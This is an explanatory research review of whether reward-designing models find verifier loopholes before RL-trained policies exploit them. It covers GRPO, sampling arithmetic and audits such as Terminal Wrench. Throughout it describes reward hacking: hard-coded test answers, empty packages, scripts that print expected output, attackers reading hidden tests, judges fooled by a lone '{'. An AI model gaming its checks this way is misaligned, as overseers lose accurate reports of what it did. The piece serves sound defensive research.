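# Whether designer models find reward loopholes before trained policies do

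## What it means for a designer or a policy to find a loophole

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, something scores the action, and training changes the system to make high-scoring actions more common. The score is the *reward*, and the rule the system uses to choose actions is its *policy*. When the system is a large language model, the action is usually text, such as a proof or a program, and engineers call the model itself the policy. The *verifier*, which scores the text, may be a program that runs tests or a second language model that acts as a judge.

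A verifier only approximates what its makers want. A *loophole* is a flaw that lets an attempt score well without doing the intended task, and an *exploit* is a particular behaviour that uses the loophole. *Reward hacking* means earning reward through exploits instead of doing the task. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses the term this way, and its examples from programming tasks include policies that manipulate the evaluation logic or exploit the test harness.

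Language models are now used to design rewards as well as being trained on them. A *designer model* writes, inspects or repairs the reward before or between training runs. The *trained policy* is the model whose behaviour the training changes. Either may find a given loophole first, and the order matters a good deal because engineers can still repair a flaw that the designer reports in time. But "find" and "first" each have several meanings here, and which model finds the loophole first depends on the meanings used.

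### A grader with three tests

Suppose a training task is to write a program that returns the largest prime factor of a whole number. The grader runs each program on 15, 28 and 97, and gives a reward of 1 if the answers are 5, 7 and 97, and 0 otherwise. The task description shows the same three pairs as examples. A program that factorises numbers will pass, but so will one that returns 5 for 15, 7 for 28 and 97 for everything else. The loophole is that the test inputs are fixed and visible, and the hard-coded program is one way to exploit this.

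Many current training runs use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. In one step, the policy reads the task and writes several answers, say eight programs, and the verifier gives each one a reward. The algorithm computes each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

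If two of the eight programs factorise properly, one hard-codes the answers and five fail, the average reward is 0.375. Each of the three passing programs has an advantage of about +1.3, and each failure about −0.8. The algorithm uses only the score, so it reinforces the hard-coded program as strongly as the two that factorise properly. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, as *RePO* (2025) points out, and the group contributes nothing to learning. An exploit is reinforced more strongly when it is the only passing answer in its group. This is more likely on difficult tasks, so they deserve particular suspicion.

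Real training runs repeat this step far more times than any reader of a grader could. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) drew 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million scored answers. Fixed rules determined the rewards, for example by comparing a final answer with the known one or running code against predefined test cases. The developers avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen reward hacking of such models in large-scale training. Fixed rules remove that weakness, but they can still contain loopholes, as the three-test grader does.

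### Two routes to the same flaw

A designer model that can read the grader's source code can look for loopholes much as a human reviewer would. It learns from the code that the inputs never change, and from the task that the policy can see them. It reasons that a lookup table would pass, writes one, runs the grader and gets a reward of 1. It can then propose a repair, such as drawing random inputs and comparing the output with that of a trusted factorising program. This is a *verifier-aware* search. In a *blind* search, the designer has only the task and must guess what the grader checks. Blind search can still succeed. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of five benchmarks for agents that work in a command terminal, which found exploitable verifiers in many tasks without access to their source code.

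The policy can find the loophole by chance, without that reasoning. Suppose that once in 2,000 attempts it fails to work out a factorising method and writes a program that just returns the examples. With 512 answers per step, this happens about once every four steps. Each occurrence earns the reward and makes the next slightly more likely, so the policy writes such programs more and more often.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) express this as a formula in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. Training can reinforce a pattern only when the policy samples it and the verifier rewards it. The policy's *propensity* is the rate at which it produces the pattern before training, and the verifier's *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers with that pattern that it accepts. The product of these two rates is the pattern's *exposure*. Multiplying exposure by the number of responses per step gives the expected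 number of rewarded exploits per step. In the invented case, this is 1/2,000 × 1 × 512, or about 0.26.

Designers and policies can find different loopholes. If the task text did not show the three pairs, a designer with the source code would find the loophole just as quickly, while the policy would have to guess the inputs and would almost never succeed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, makes the general point that a policy can exploit a systematic false positive only if it can reach the trigger. A designer can therefore report real loopholes that no policy will ever use. Loopholes that a policy can reach but a designer may miss are more worrying. For example, some of the judge models that Lyu and colleagues audited accept a lone "{" as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. A designer can read a judge model's instructions, but they would not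 reveal this flaw. The designer has to try the string or know from earlier research that such strings work.

### How language models came to write rewards

Writing a reward by hand is slow and unreliable. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% said that their rewards were sub-optimal. The *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) lists "reward designer" as one of four roles that language models play in reinforcement learning.

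Eureka is the best-known early system of this kind. It used GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots, in tasks such as opening a cabinet or turning an object in a mechanical hand. The procedure ran as follows:

1. GPT-4 received a description of the task in ordinary language and the source code of the simulated environment, without any existing reward. The code told it which quantities a reward could use, such as the position of a fingertip.
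2. It wrote 16 candidate reward functions independently of each other. Some would not run, but with 16 samples at least one did in every environment tried.
3. Reinforcement learning trained a policy on the candidates, and a separate *fitness function* scored the resulting policies. For the cabinet task this function simply checked whether the door had opened beyond a set distance.
4. The system took the best candidate and wrote a textual report on its training, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection. The report listed the values of each component of the reward, and the fitness score, at several points during training.
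5. GPT-4 read the report and wrote 16 new candidates. Its instructions included hints for diagnosis: if success stayed near zero, rewrite the whole reward; if a component hardly changed, rescale, rewrite or discard it.

Each search went through five such rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per environment, so they chose each final reward from up to 400 candidates. The chosen rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. On one of the two groups of tasks, giving GPT-4 only the fitness score, without the textual report, lowered the average normalised result by 28.6%.

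Two features of Eureka's procedure matter more here than its success rate. First, GPT-4 learned that a reward was bad mainly from the results of training on it. If a policy collected a large distance bonus without ever opening the cabinet, the report would show a high value for that component beside a low success rate, and GPT-4 could correct the flaw in the next candidate. Such a correction gives little evidence that GPT-4 could have foreseen the flaw. Second, Eureka selected rewards using an external measure of success, the fitness function, so any loophole in that function would have affected the selection. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this measure may not match what people want. When they instead had a human describe the desired running style of a simulated humanoid, most of 20 users preferred the resulting gait, although it was slower and the fitness function rewarded speed.

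Later research has worked on both features. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, treat the external measure as Eureka's main limitation, and their system has language models derive the measure from a description of the task. This saves labour but removes an independent check, since a model that misreads the task may write the same mistake into both the reward and the measure. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHyVE*, keep a separate measure and treat each reward as a hypothesis. They copy a partly trained policy, train each copy briefly on a different candidate reward, and compare the copies. The rankings were unreliable while the policy was still weak. Their experiments test which reward trains a policy best, not which one has loopholes, but the same problem probably applies to loopholes, because a short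 trial with a weak policy is poor evidence about what a stronger one will do.

### Designers that write the verifier

Eureka-style reward writing continues in robotics, where the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) still treats Eureka as the standard example. In language model training, the designer now often writes the task and the environment as well as the verifier. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an agent that built 1,827 environments this way. The agent proposes a simple task with a solution and a verification function, both in Python. If the solution fails verification, the agent revises the solution or the function until the solution passes, then makes the task harder and repeats the process. *Agent World Model* (2026) takes a similar approach, with a database, a set of tools and checking code that defines the reward.

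Here the designer tests its verifier before any policy trains on it, which is an improvement on Eureka. But the test is a single solution that ought to pass, so it can catch a verifier that rejects good work but not one that accepts bad work. The three-test grader would easily pass this check. Eureka also had a fitness function separate from the reward, whereas here the verifier is itself the measure of success, so a policy that exploits it looks the same in the training record as one that has learned the task.

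*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current models do this work. It asked 19 models to write verifiers for 222 tasks and ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden cases, which included deliberate attacks. The share of attacks that got through ranged from 0.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 13.6% for Qwen3.7 Plus. These figures make the models look somewhat better than they were, because the verifiers also rejected many valid solutions. No model's verifiers accepted more than 70.2% of them, and some verifiers rejected everything, which stops every attack but is useless as a reward. Yin and colleagues also examined selected cases to see why the designers' own tests had missed such errors. Some designers had submitted a verifier without confirming that it accepted any correct solution. Others had tested the verifier only on solutions that shared its mistaken assumptions, so the tests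 could not expose those assumptions. A search for loopholes could fail in a similar way, because a designer that overlooked a possibility while writing a check may overlook it again while attacking the check.

### Before what?

The claim that a designer finds a loophole "before" the policy can refer to three different moments.

The simplest deadline for reporting a loophole is the start of training. If engineers learn of the loophole by then, they can fix the reward before it affects the policy. Lyu and colleagues follow this standard by recording their predictions before each run.

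A policy could also be said to find a loophole when it first produces the exploit, which may happen before or after training starts. In 174,760 responses from the untrained model that Lyu and colleagues used, 19 belonged to one of 14 known families of exploit, or about one in 9,200. No audit could have found those exploits first in this sense, because the model could already write them. Other exploits seem to require skills that the policy acquires during training. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* that hardening a verifier in advance tests it only against the initial policy, and so misses weaknesses that appear after tens of training steps.

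Papers also differ on when an exploit takes over. Deng and colleagues define the *onset* of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled attempts are hacks. Lyu and colleagues use a much lower threshold, a rise of five percentage points that holds for two consecutive evaluations. The same warning could therefore come before the onset by the first definition and after it by the second. There may be ample time to give a warning. In an unprotected run by Lu and colleagues, hacking stayed low for 50 steps, or 12,800 attempts, and they place the onset at step 72. However, that policy's preliminary training had included 3,000 examples of hacking, so the run does not show how long a policy takes to discover an exploit without them.

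### Finding as producing, earning, learning and recognising

"Finding" is just as ambiguous. A policy *produces* an exploit when it writes the hard-coded program, even if the grader rejects it. It *earns reward* for the exploit when the grader accepts the program. It *learns* the exploit when training makes it write such programs more often. A model *recognises* the exploit as a cheat when it can tell that the program passes without doing the task.

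None of these guarantees the next. In one control run by Lyu and colleagues, a policy with no special preparation was trained against a judge with known weaknesses. It produced 5 responses of the relevant kinds in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit the judge. Reward does not always lead to learning either. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a policy did not learn to exploit a false positive that occurred only half the time, because the average advantage was too small. A policy may also exploit a loophole without recognizing it as one. GRPO responds only to the score, so a policy may learn to hard-code every answer without representing this as cheating.

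A designer goes through these events in a different order. It typically recognises a weakness first, then writes an exploit, then runs the verifier to see whether the exploit earns the reward. Its weights do not change. Recognition alone is only a suspicion, and a designer that calls every part of a grader potentially unsafe will always have mentioned the right one. To compare designers and policies fairly, researchers need an event that both can reach. The natural choice is a concrete attempt that the verifier accepts and a separate, trustworthy check rejects. Lyu and colleagues have such a check, a rule-based marker hidden from the policy, which agreed with blind marking by hand on 195 of 200 responses.

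### Capability parity and discovery parity

A designer and a policy have *capability parity* when they perform equally well on ordinary tasks. They have *discovery parity* when the designer finds, before training starts, the exploits that the policy would come to use. The more exact question is whether capability parity implies discovery parity.

In some places, it is close to normal practice for the designer and the policy to be equally capable. *DeepSeek-V3.2* mentions an agent that sets up environments for programming tasks and runs on DeepSeek-V3.2 itself. But equal success at solving tasks, the usual evidence of equal capability, doesn't show that the designer can think of anything the policy can do, even if the designer can also read the verifier. Yin and colleagues stress that checking is a different job, because a solver needs only one valid solution, whereas a verifier has to accept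 all of them and reject everything else. Models that match at the start of training may also differ later, because training changes the policy but not the designer.

Discovery parity also comes in degrees. A designer may foresee nine of the ten exploits that a policy later adopts. Closing those nine may not be enough, because if the policy can still reach the tenth, training can reinforce it just as it would have reinforced the others.

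## Theory: what equal capability implies about finding loopholes

The argument for discovery parity is that a designer as capable as the policy can write any exploit the policy can. Given some time before training, it should therefore find the exploits the policy would come to use. However, the designer may never write an exploit it is able to write, because it normally makes far fewer attempts than the policy. A simple sampling model shows how much the number of attempts matters.

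### A sampling model

Let p be the probability that the policy writes a particular exploit in a given response, and N the number of responses in the training run. If p stays constant and the responses are independent, the policy writes the exploit at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Likewise, a designer that proposes the exploit with probability q in each of k attempts finds it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k.

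Suppose p is 1 in 10,000. Each training run by Lyu and colleagues had 300 steps of 256 responses, so N is 76,800. Over such a run, the policy would write the exploit about 8 times on average, and the chance that it never does so is less than 1 in 2,000. Now suppose the designer proposes the exploit in 2% of its attempts, 200 times the policy's rate. In 50 attempts, it has a 64% chance of finding the exploit. To match the policy's chance in 50 attempts, it would need a q of about 14%.

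These rates are invented, but they illustrate how equal scores on ordinary tasks leave all four quantities undetermined. If an equally capable designer also had the policy's rate of 1 in 10,000, it would have only a 0.5% chance of finding the exploit in 50 attempts. The argument that the designer finds loopholes first therefore depends on whatever raises q well above p.

### One flaw against all of them

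A verifier usually has more than one loophole. Suppose it has ten, each with the same p and q, and that the designer's chances of finding them are independent. The designer then finds all ten with probability 0.64^10, or about 1%. On average it finds 6.4 and misses 3.6, and the policy will almost certainly write an exploit for each one that remains. Defenders in computer security face the same problem, since an attacker needs only one hole that they missed.

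The figure of 1% depends heavily on the assumptions, however. The table varies them one at a time.

| Assumption about the ten loopholes | Chance that the designer closes all ten |
|---|---|
| Independent, 50 attempts | 1% |
| Independent, 260 attempts | 95% |
| One insight reveals all ten, 50 attempts | 64% |
| Two classes of five, and finding any member closes its class, 50 attempts | 99% |
| The designer never thinks of one of them, any number of attempts | 0% |

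Real loopholes are seldom independent. A designer that notices the fixed inputs in the prime-factor grader can prevent several exploits at once by drawing fresh random inputs instead. These include exploits such as a lookup table, a chain of if-statements and a program that copies the answers from the task description. When one repair prevents a whole class of exploits like this, the designer needs to think of only one exploit in each class.

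More attempts also help. The 260 attempts in the second row are about a third of one percent of the policy's 76,800, so the policy's larger number of attempts is not a decisive advantage by itself if q really is 2% for every loophole. The blind spot in the last row is more worrying, because further attempts don't help with it and an average q of 2% can hide it. If q is 4% for five of the loopholes and zero for the other five, a designer making 50 attempts finds each of the first five with probability 87% and never finds the others. Attempts by one model from one prompt also tend to repeat each other, so 50 attempts may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones.

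### From writing an exploit to learning it

In the model so far, the policy succeeds as soon as it writes the exploit, but writing it a few times may not be enough for training to make it common. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika et al., 2026) measured how often a rare action has to succeed before GRPO makes it common. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles. In one example, a key usually opens a chest, but in some games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. The researchers wrote all the games in the training data, so they could control how often a model would try the hammer at the right moment.

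GRPO compares attempts within a group, so the researchers counted groups in which at least one attempt switched to the hammer and won. A run had an even chance of learning to switch when the expected number of such groups was about 35. The chance was one in ten at about 10 groups and nine in ten at about 80.

In the invented case, 76,800 responses in groups of eight make 9,600 groups, and fewer than 8 of them would contain the exploit. The policy would therefore write the exploit but probably not learn it. For an even chance of learning it, p would have to be about 1 in 2,200. The exact threshold should not be applied to large models, because the puzzle models had at most 85 million parameters and the threshold changed with the learning rate, the optimiser and the size of the model. But Lyu and colleagues trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters and counted hundreds of rewarded responses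 before it learned any exploit, so 8 would probably be too few for a larger model too.

Below the threshold, training kept rewarding the key, which usually worked, and cut the model's already small probability of using the hammer by between a quarter and a half. An exploit could fade in the same way when honest solutions earn most of the reward. In that case, neither the designer nor the policy finds the loophole in any practical sense, at least in that run.

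Learning also depends on how the attempts are grouped, not just on their number, N. With 102,400 attempts in groups of 256, only 1 of 10 runs learned to switch, whereas 9 of 10 did with the same number in groups of 4 or 16. A second successful attempt in a group adds little, so many small groups produce more learning than a few large ones. Run length matters too. With four to eight times the usual budget, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned on the usual budget. A short pilot without hacking is therefore weak evidence that a full run will be free of it.

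Most runs learned to switch tools on all nine tested rules or on none. Successful runs learned a general habit, "after the default fails, try the other tool", and one applied it to a rule on which the policy had never tried the alternative during training. If exploits generalise in this way, the rewarded groups from all ten loopholes add up. At 7.7 groups per loophole, the total is 77, which on the puzzle models' scale gives the policy a nearly nine in ten chance of learning to cheat. If a designer closes 6.4 of the ten loopholes, about 28 groups remain and the chance falls below one half. A designer that almost never closes every loophole may therefore still prevent a good deal of hacking.

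### What favours the designer

The designer's clearest advantage is that it can read the verifier's source code while searching for loopholes, whereas a policy without that access learns only from the scores of the answers it gives. The repair contests described later measure this benefit.

People can also ask the designer to cheat. The policy's p is the rate at which it writes an exploit when told to solve the task, and for most models on most tasks that rate is low. A designer told to break the verifier tries to do so on every attempt. A q 200 times as high as p is therefore plausible, even when the same model fills both roles.

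The designer doesn't need to solve a task to find a flaw in its grader. For example, it can submit an empty answer or a stray symbol to a grader for hard mathematics problems. If the grader accepts it, the flaw is clear without knowing the right answer. The designer can therefore find loopholes in graders for tasks well beyond its own ability, as long as the exploit is recognisably not a solution.

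Finally, the designer can sample the policy before training and read its responses. Lyu and colleagues drew 4,000 responses from each starting policy, about 5% of the number in a training run. An exploit with a p of 1 in 10,000 would appear in such a sample only a third of the time. One with a p of 1 in 2,200, the even-chance rate in the calculation above, would appear 84% of the time. Sampling is therefore best at catching the exploits that training is most likely to reinforce. Even if an exploit appears in none of the 4,000 responses, its p could still be as high as about 1 in 1,300 (at 95% confidence), and at that rate it would occur nearly 60 times in the full run.

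Statistical extrapolation from such samples can estimate risk at larger scales. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each query in an evaluation set is to elicit an unwanted behaviour, then fits an extreme-value distribution to forecast the risk at the much larger scale of deployment. These forecasts assume that later queries resemble the evaluation set. Reinforcement learning also changes the policy, so a forecast from its starting state may soon be out of date.

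### What favours the policy

Training runs can be much larger than the 76,800 responses in the example. The run behind DeepSeek-R1 scored about 5.3 million answers, so an exploit with a one-in-a-million chance per response would occur about five times. A designer that sampled 4,000 responses from the same model would have a 0.4% chance of seeing it. The puzzle experiments suggest that five occurrences may be too few for the policy to learn the exploit, but large runs clearly produce behaviour that any sample of practical size would almost certainly miss.

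The policy can also build an exploit in stages if the verifier rewards each stage. Suppose an exploit has three parts and the policy adds each independently with probability 1 in 100. The complete exploit occurs once in a million responses, so a run of 76,800 will probably never contain it. But if the verifier gives partial credit for the first part, the policy receives that credit about 770 times, and training makes the part common. Once nearly every response contains it, the first two parts occur together once in 100 responses instead of once in 10,000, and the process can repeat. A designer can work in stages too, but it has to recognise that an incomplete exploit is worth pursuing. An all-or-nothing reward gives no partial credit within a task, although easier tasks may still reward the early parts.

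The policy can find an exploit, such as the lone "{" that some judge models accept, without an explanation for why it works. A designer that works by reasoning will tend to propose exploits that have an explanation, and the ones it misses are likely to be those without one. It can partly make up for this by trying random strings, but then it is searching more like a policy.

The difference between a designer that reasons and a policy that finds loopholes by chance is shrinking. Many current policies write out long reasoning before they answer, and those that act as agents can open files and run code. Such a policy can guess how the grader works, test the guess and revise it within a single attempt. If this raised p to the designer's 2%, the policy would write the exploit about 1,500 times in the run instead of 8. Written reasoning about the grader may also help the engineers, since a monitor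 can read it.

### Does training only reweight what the model already samples?

The short argument for discovery parity would be stronger if reinforcement learning never enabled a policy to write anything its starting model could not. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for this view. It studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check supplies the reward, and measures *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Trained models did better when k was small, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model of 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9% at k = 128. The starting models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained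 models' solutions. The paper concludes that current training makes existing solutions more frequent without adding new ones.

If the same holds for exploits, every exploit that a policy will learn already has some probability at the start, and a designer can find it by sampling, but this may take many samples. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coverage coefficient as the largest ratio of a response's probability under the ideal trained policy to its probability under the starting model. It is roughly the number of responses one must draw before a high reward turns up by chance. For a simplified class of models, they prove that any algorithm that explores by sampling needs at least about that many samples, up to a ceiling that depends on how strongly training penalises departures from the starting model.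 Deliberate exploration can reduce the number of responses that must be scored, but it is still subject to this lower bound on samples. The same bound applies to a designer that only samples the policy. A designer that reads the verifier's code has information that the theorem leaves out, so it may be able to find exploits with fewer samples.

In several replies, researchers have questioned whether pass@k supports Yue and colleagues' conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a success only when both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and by that measure a trained model beat its starting model at every k up to 1,024. This objection is fair for reasoning ability but matters less for loopholes, because an exploit earns its reward even if the reasoning behind it is unsound.

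*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) raises an objection that does apply here. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. Further training on that problem cannot raise its pass@256 but still narrows the range of answers, so the average pass@256 can fall even while the policy learns to solve new problems. Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable during training, although a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. These results do not prove that the starting model could not produce the new solutions, since a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would appear in only 2.5% of sets of 256 attempts.

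Controlled experiments give more direct evidence that training can produce new strategies. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that a model trained in stages fully solved a family of synthetic problems chosen to require strategies it initially lacked. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves simple skills until the model can chain them into solutions it could not reach before. However, in *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues found that more questions lost a verified solution through training than gained one. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found changes in the model's outputs but not in its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

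The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that the answer depends on how close a task is to the limit of the starting model's ability. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports compatible results. Training on a mixture of problems mostly improved performance on the easy ones. Hard problems did more to extend what the model could solve, but prolonged training on them made it forget easier ones. Exploits also have their largest advantage on hard problems, so an audit of the starting policy may be least complete there.

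For agents that act over many steps, the evidence is mixed. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compares how much starting and trained models gain from extra attempts on agent tasks, and finds that training reduces this gain even within a single domain. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, instead found that trained agents stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts grew. The trained agents were much better at recovering from errors, and they completed long sequences that the starting model would rarely have completed, even though each step was plausible under that model. Their individual steps were no better on average. In a programming environment, the trained agent's next step was better than the starting model's in only 46.8% of the situations compared.

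An exploit could have the same structure. Listing the files in a directory, opening a test script, changing a setting and rerunning the tests are all ordinary actions, but a starting policy might almost never do them all in sequence. Sampling that policy would not reveal the exploit, but a designer that read the test harness might see it at once.

If training only reweights existing behaviour, a designer can in principle find every future exploit by sampling, but may need an impractical number of samples. If training also builds new behaviour, an audit of the starting policy cannot be complete, and the designer has to predict exploits from the code or repeat the audit as the policy changes. The reweighting view probably fits crude exploits such as the lone "{" better than long attacks on a test harness, though nearly all of this evidence concerns correct solutions rather than exploits. Yue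 and colleagues also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, does add new patterns. A distilled policy may therefore be able to produce exploits that a designer with the policy's original weights cannot.

### What the training record can reveal

When a policy finds a loophole first, the engineers may not learn of it. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a result about what can be learned from the record of a training run. They assume that the verifier passes or fails each response, applies the same rule throughout training, and accepts every correct response. Its only errors are therefore incorrect responses that it accepts, which they call hacks. The record contains all the tasks, responses and verifier labels, as well as the policy's weights, probabilities and gradients, but no information about correctness beyond the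 verifier's labels.

The proof compares an imaginary world in which every response the verifier accepts is correct with one in which some accepted responses are hacks. Training starts from the same weights in both worlds and makes the same random choices. The policy therefore receives the same first task and writes the same response, the verifier gives the same label, and the weights change in the same way. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so both runs leave the same record. An alarm that depends only on this record goes off in both worlds or in neither, so its detection rate equals its false alarm rate.

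Even if a monitor knows that hacks exist, it can't tell from the record alone which accepted responses are hacks. If some accepted responses are correct and the others are hacks, swapping the two groups leaves the record unchanged, so any verdict the monitor gives on an accepted response is wrong in one of the two cases. For the same reason, no automatic correction based on the record alone is guaranteed to make hacks rarer without also making correct responses rarer. This includes the common method of penalising a policy for moving away from its starting point, which limits how far the policy moves but doesn't ensure that it moves towards correct answers.

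The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every division of the accepted responses into correct and incorrect. As Moya and colleagues point out, it does not mean that every monitor fails on every task. Anyone who knows what a prime factor is can read the hard-coded program in the record and see that it is wrong. That knowledge comes from outside the verifier, and it excludes the divisions in which the program counts as correct. A designer model that reads the policy's responses can supply such knowledge if its judgement is sound.

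An experiment by Moya and colleagues shows how misleading the reward can be. They trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each task included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying it was a hack. After training with GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test tasks, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had included hacks in the model's preliminary training, so the policy amplified an exploit it already had rather than discovering one. When they checked a random quarter of the accepted responses during training and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% of the final responses were correct.

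Independent checks of this kind work best once an exploit is fairly common. If hacks make up 1% of accepted responses, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they make up 1 in 10,000, the same chance requires about 30,000 checks. Spot checks of a practical size therefore tend to catch an exploit only after training has begun to make it more common.

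## Audits: what models find when asked to inspect a reward before training

In an audit, a model or a program attacks the verifier before any policy trains on it by submitting answers that should fail. The auditors count the ones that pass. The results are hard to interpret because some reported exploits are legitimate solutions and nobody knows how many exploits the search missed.

### Three models told to cheat

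*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks. Each task asks an agent to do something in a command terminal, such as configure a server or train a model, and comes with its own tests. The attackers, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, received the task description and were told to pass the tests without doing the task as intended. They were not shown the tests, but in 529 of the successful hacks the attacker still read the tests or an answer key.

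In the first stage of the search, more than 40,000 trials produced at least one apparent hack on each of 395 tasks. The researchers then attacked those tasks more thoroughly and confirmed 331 as hackable. The published dataset contains 6,289 attack runs on the confirmed tasks. The attacker earned the reward by cheating in 3,632 runs, earned it honestly in 1,216, and earned no reward in 1,441. The 58% rate of successful cheating is weak evidence about ordinary tasks, because the researchers had already selected hackable ones.

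In one task, the agent must install a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. The attackers found several ways to avoid the work. One attacker built empty software packages with the right names, and another replaced the program that reports the resolutions with a script that prints the three expected lines. The most common type of hack, present in 2,243 runs, was a solution that passed every test but contained no real logic.

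A language model judged which passing runs were hacks, because models told to cheat don't always do so. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 1,027 of its 2,146 passing runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 38 of 1,533. If the researchers had counted every passing run as an exploit, a quarter of their exploits would have been false. They checked the judge's verdicts by hand on the first 49 environments with a confirmed hack and found no false positives. If those 49 were typical, the true error rate could still be as high as 6% (at 95% confidence).

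### Conflicting counts from one audit

Two later papers by overlapping teams describe the same audit but give different totals. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reported one total in June, and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* reported the other in October. The table separates SETA, a set of 1,376 automatically generated tasks, from the other four benchmarks.

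| Source | Hackable environments | In SETA | In the other four | In Terminal Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues (April) | 331 of 1,860 (18%) | 241 | 90 | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues (June) | 323 of 1,968 (16%) | 238 | 85 | 13 of 89 |
| *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening* (October) | 409 of 1,860 (22%) | 238 | 171 | 47 of 89 |

The difference between 1,968 and 1,860 comes from 108 tasks that the original Terminal Bench shares with two of the other benchmarks (88 with Terminal Bench 2.0 and 20 with another). Zhong and colleagues counted these tasks twice in the total but only once among the hackable environments. With 1,860 as the denominator, their rate would be 17%.

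The rise from 323 to 409 is harder to explain. The June and October papers both report 3,632 hacks out of the same 4,848 passing runs. All 86 additional environments lie outside SETA, and the description of the audit gives no reason for them. A looser definition of a hack should also have raised the number of hacks. Double counting can't be the cause either, because the April list has only 107 entries outside SETA even when shared tasks count twice. The October count probably includes environments hacked in other runs, which the total of 3,632 leaves out, but this is a guess.

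Only the lower count can be traced to a public dataset, so 16–18% is the safer figure for what this audit demonstrated. It probably underestimates how many tasks are hackable. Zhong and colleagues later selected 77 Terminal Bench tasks, of which the audit had flagged 28. Gemini 3.1 Pro, attacking blind with three attempts per task, passed the verifier on 43 of the 77. A judge considered about a tenth of the passing attack runs legitimate, which is probably too few to explain the difference between 28 and 43.

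The threshold for calling something a hack matters too. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) notes that the dataset's hacks folder contains both serious exploits and ones that the dataset's makers labelled non-serious.

### When the exploit is the correct answer

Rajan (2026) examined false alarms more closely in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. The audit used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bugs in open-source software. Each task gives an agent a bug report and the code, and the agent's change, or *patch*, counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. An auditor can compare a suspicious patch with the developers' own fix, called the gold patch.

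In the first version of the study, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote deliberately incorrect patches for 49 tasks. After an initial attempt, it had two more rounds in which it could learn from earlier failures. Rajan counted a task as hackable if at least one patch passed the project's tests. The first round succeeded on 9 tasks and the later rounds added 5, so 28.5% of the tasks were hackable. The model calls cost about six dollars in total.

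That procedure assumes that a patch is wrong because the attacker was asked for one that changed the program's behaviour yet passed the tests. In a revised version, Rajan compared the patches with the gold patch, first as text and then by running both on the same inputs. In three of the 14 tasks, the attacker's only passing patches were correct fixes.

The rate depends heavily on what evidence of a hack is required and on who attacks:

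| Attacker and standard of evidence | Share of the 49 tasks |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4; any patch that passes the tests | 29% |
| Sonnet 4; patch also behaves differently from the gold patch | 22% |
| Sonnet 4; a human reader calls the patch a hack | 16% |
| Sonnet 4; patch differs on an input described in the bug report | 8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the gold patch; patch behaves differently | 58% |
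| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the gold patch; patch behaves differently | 32% |

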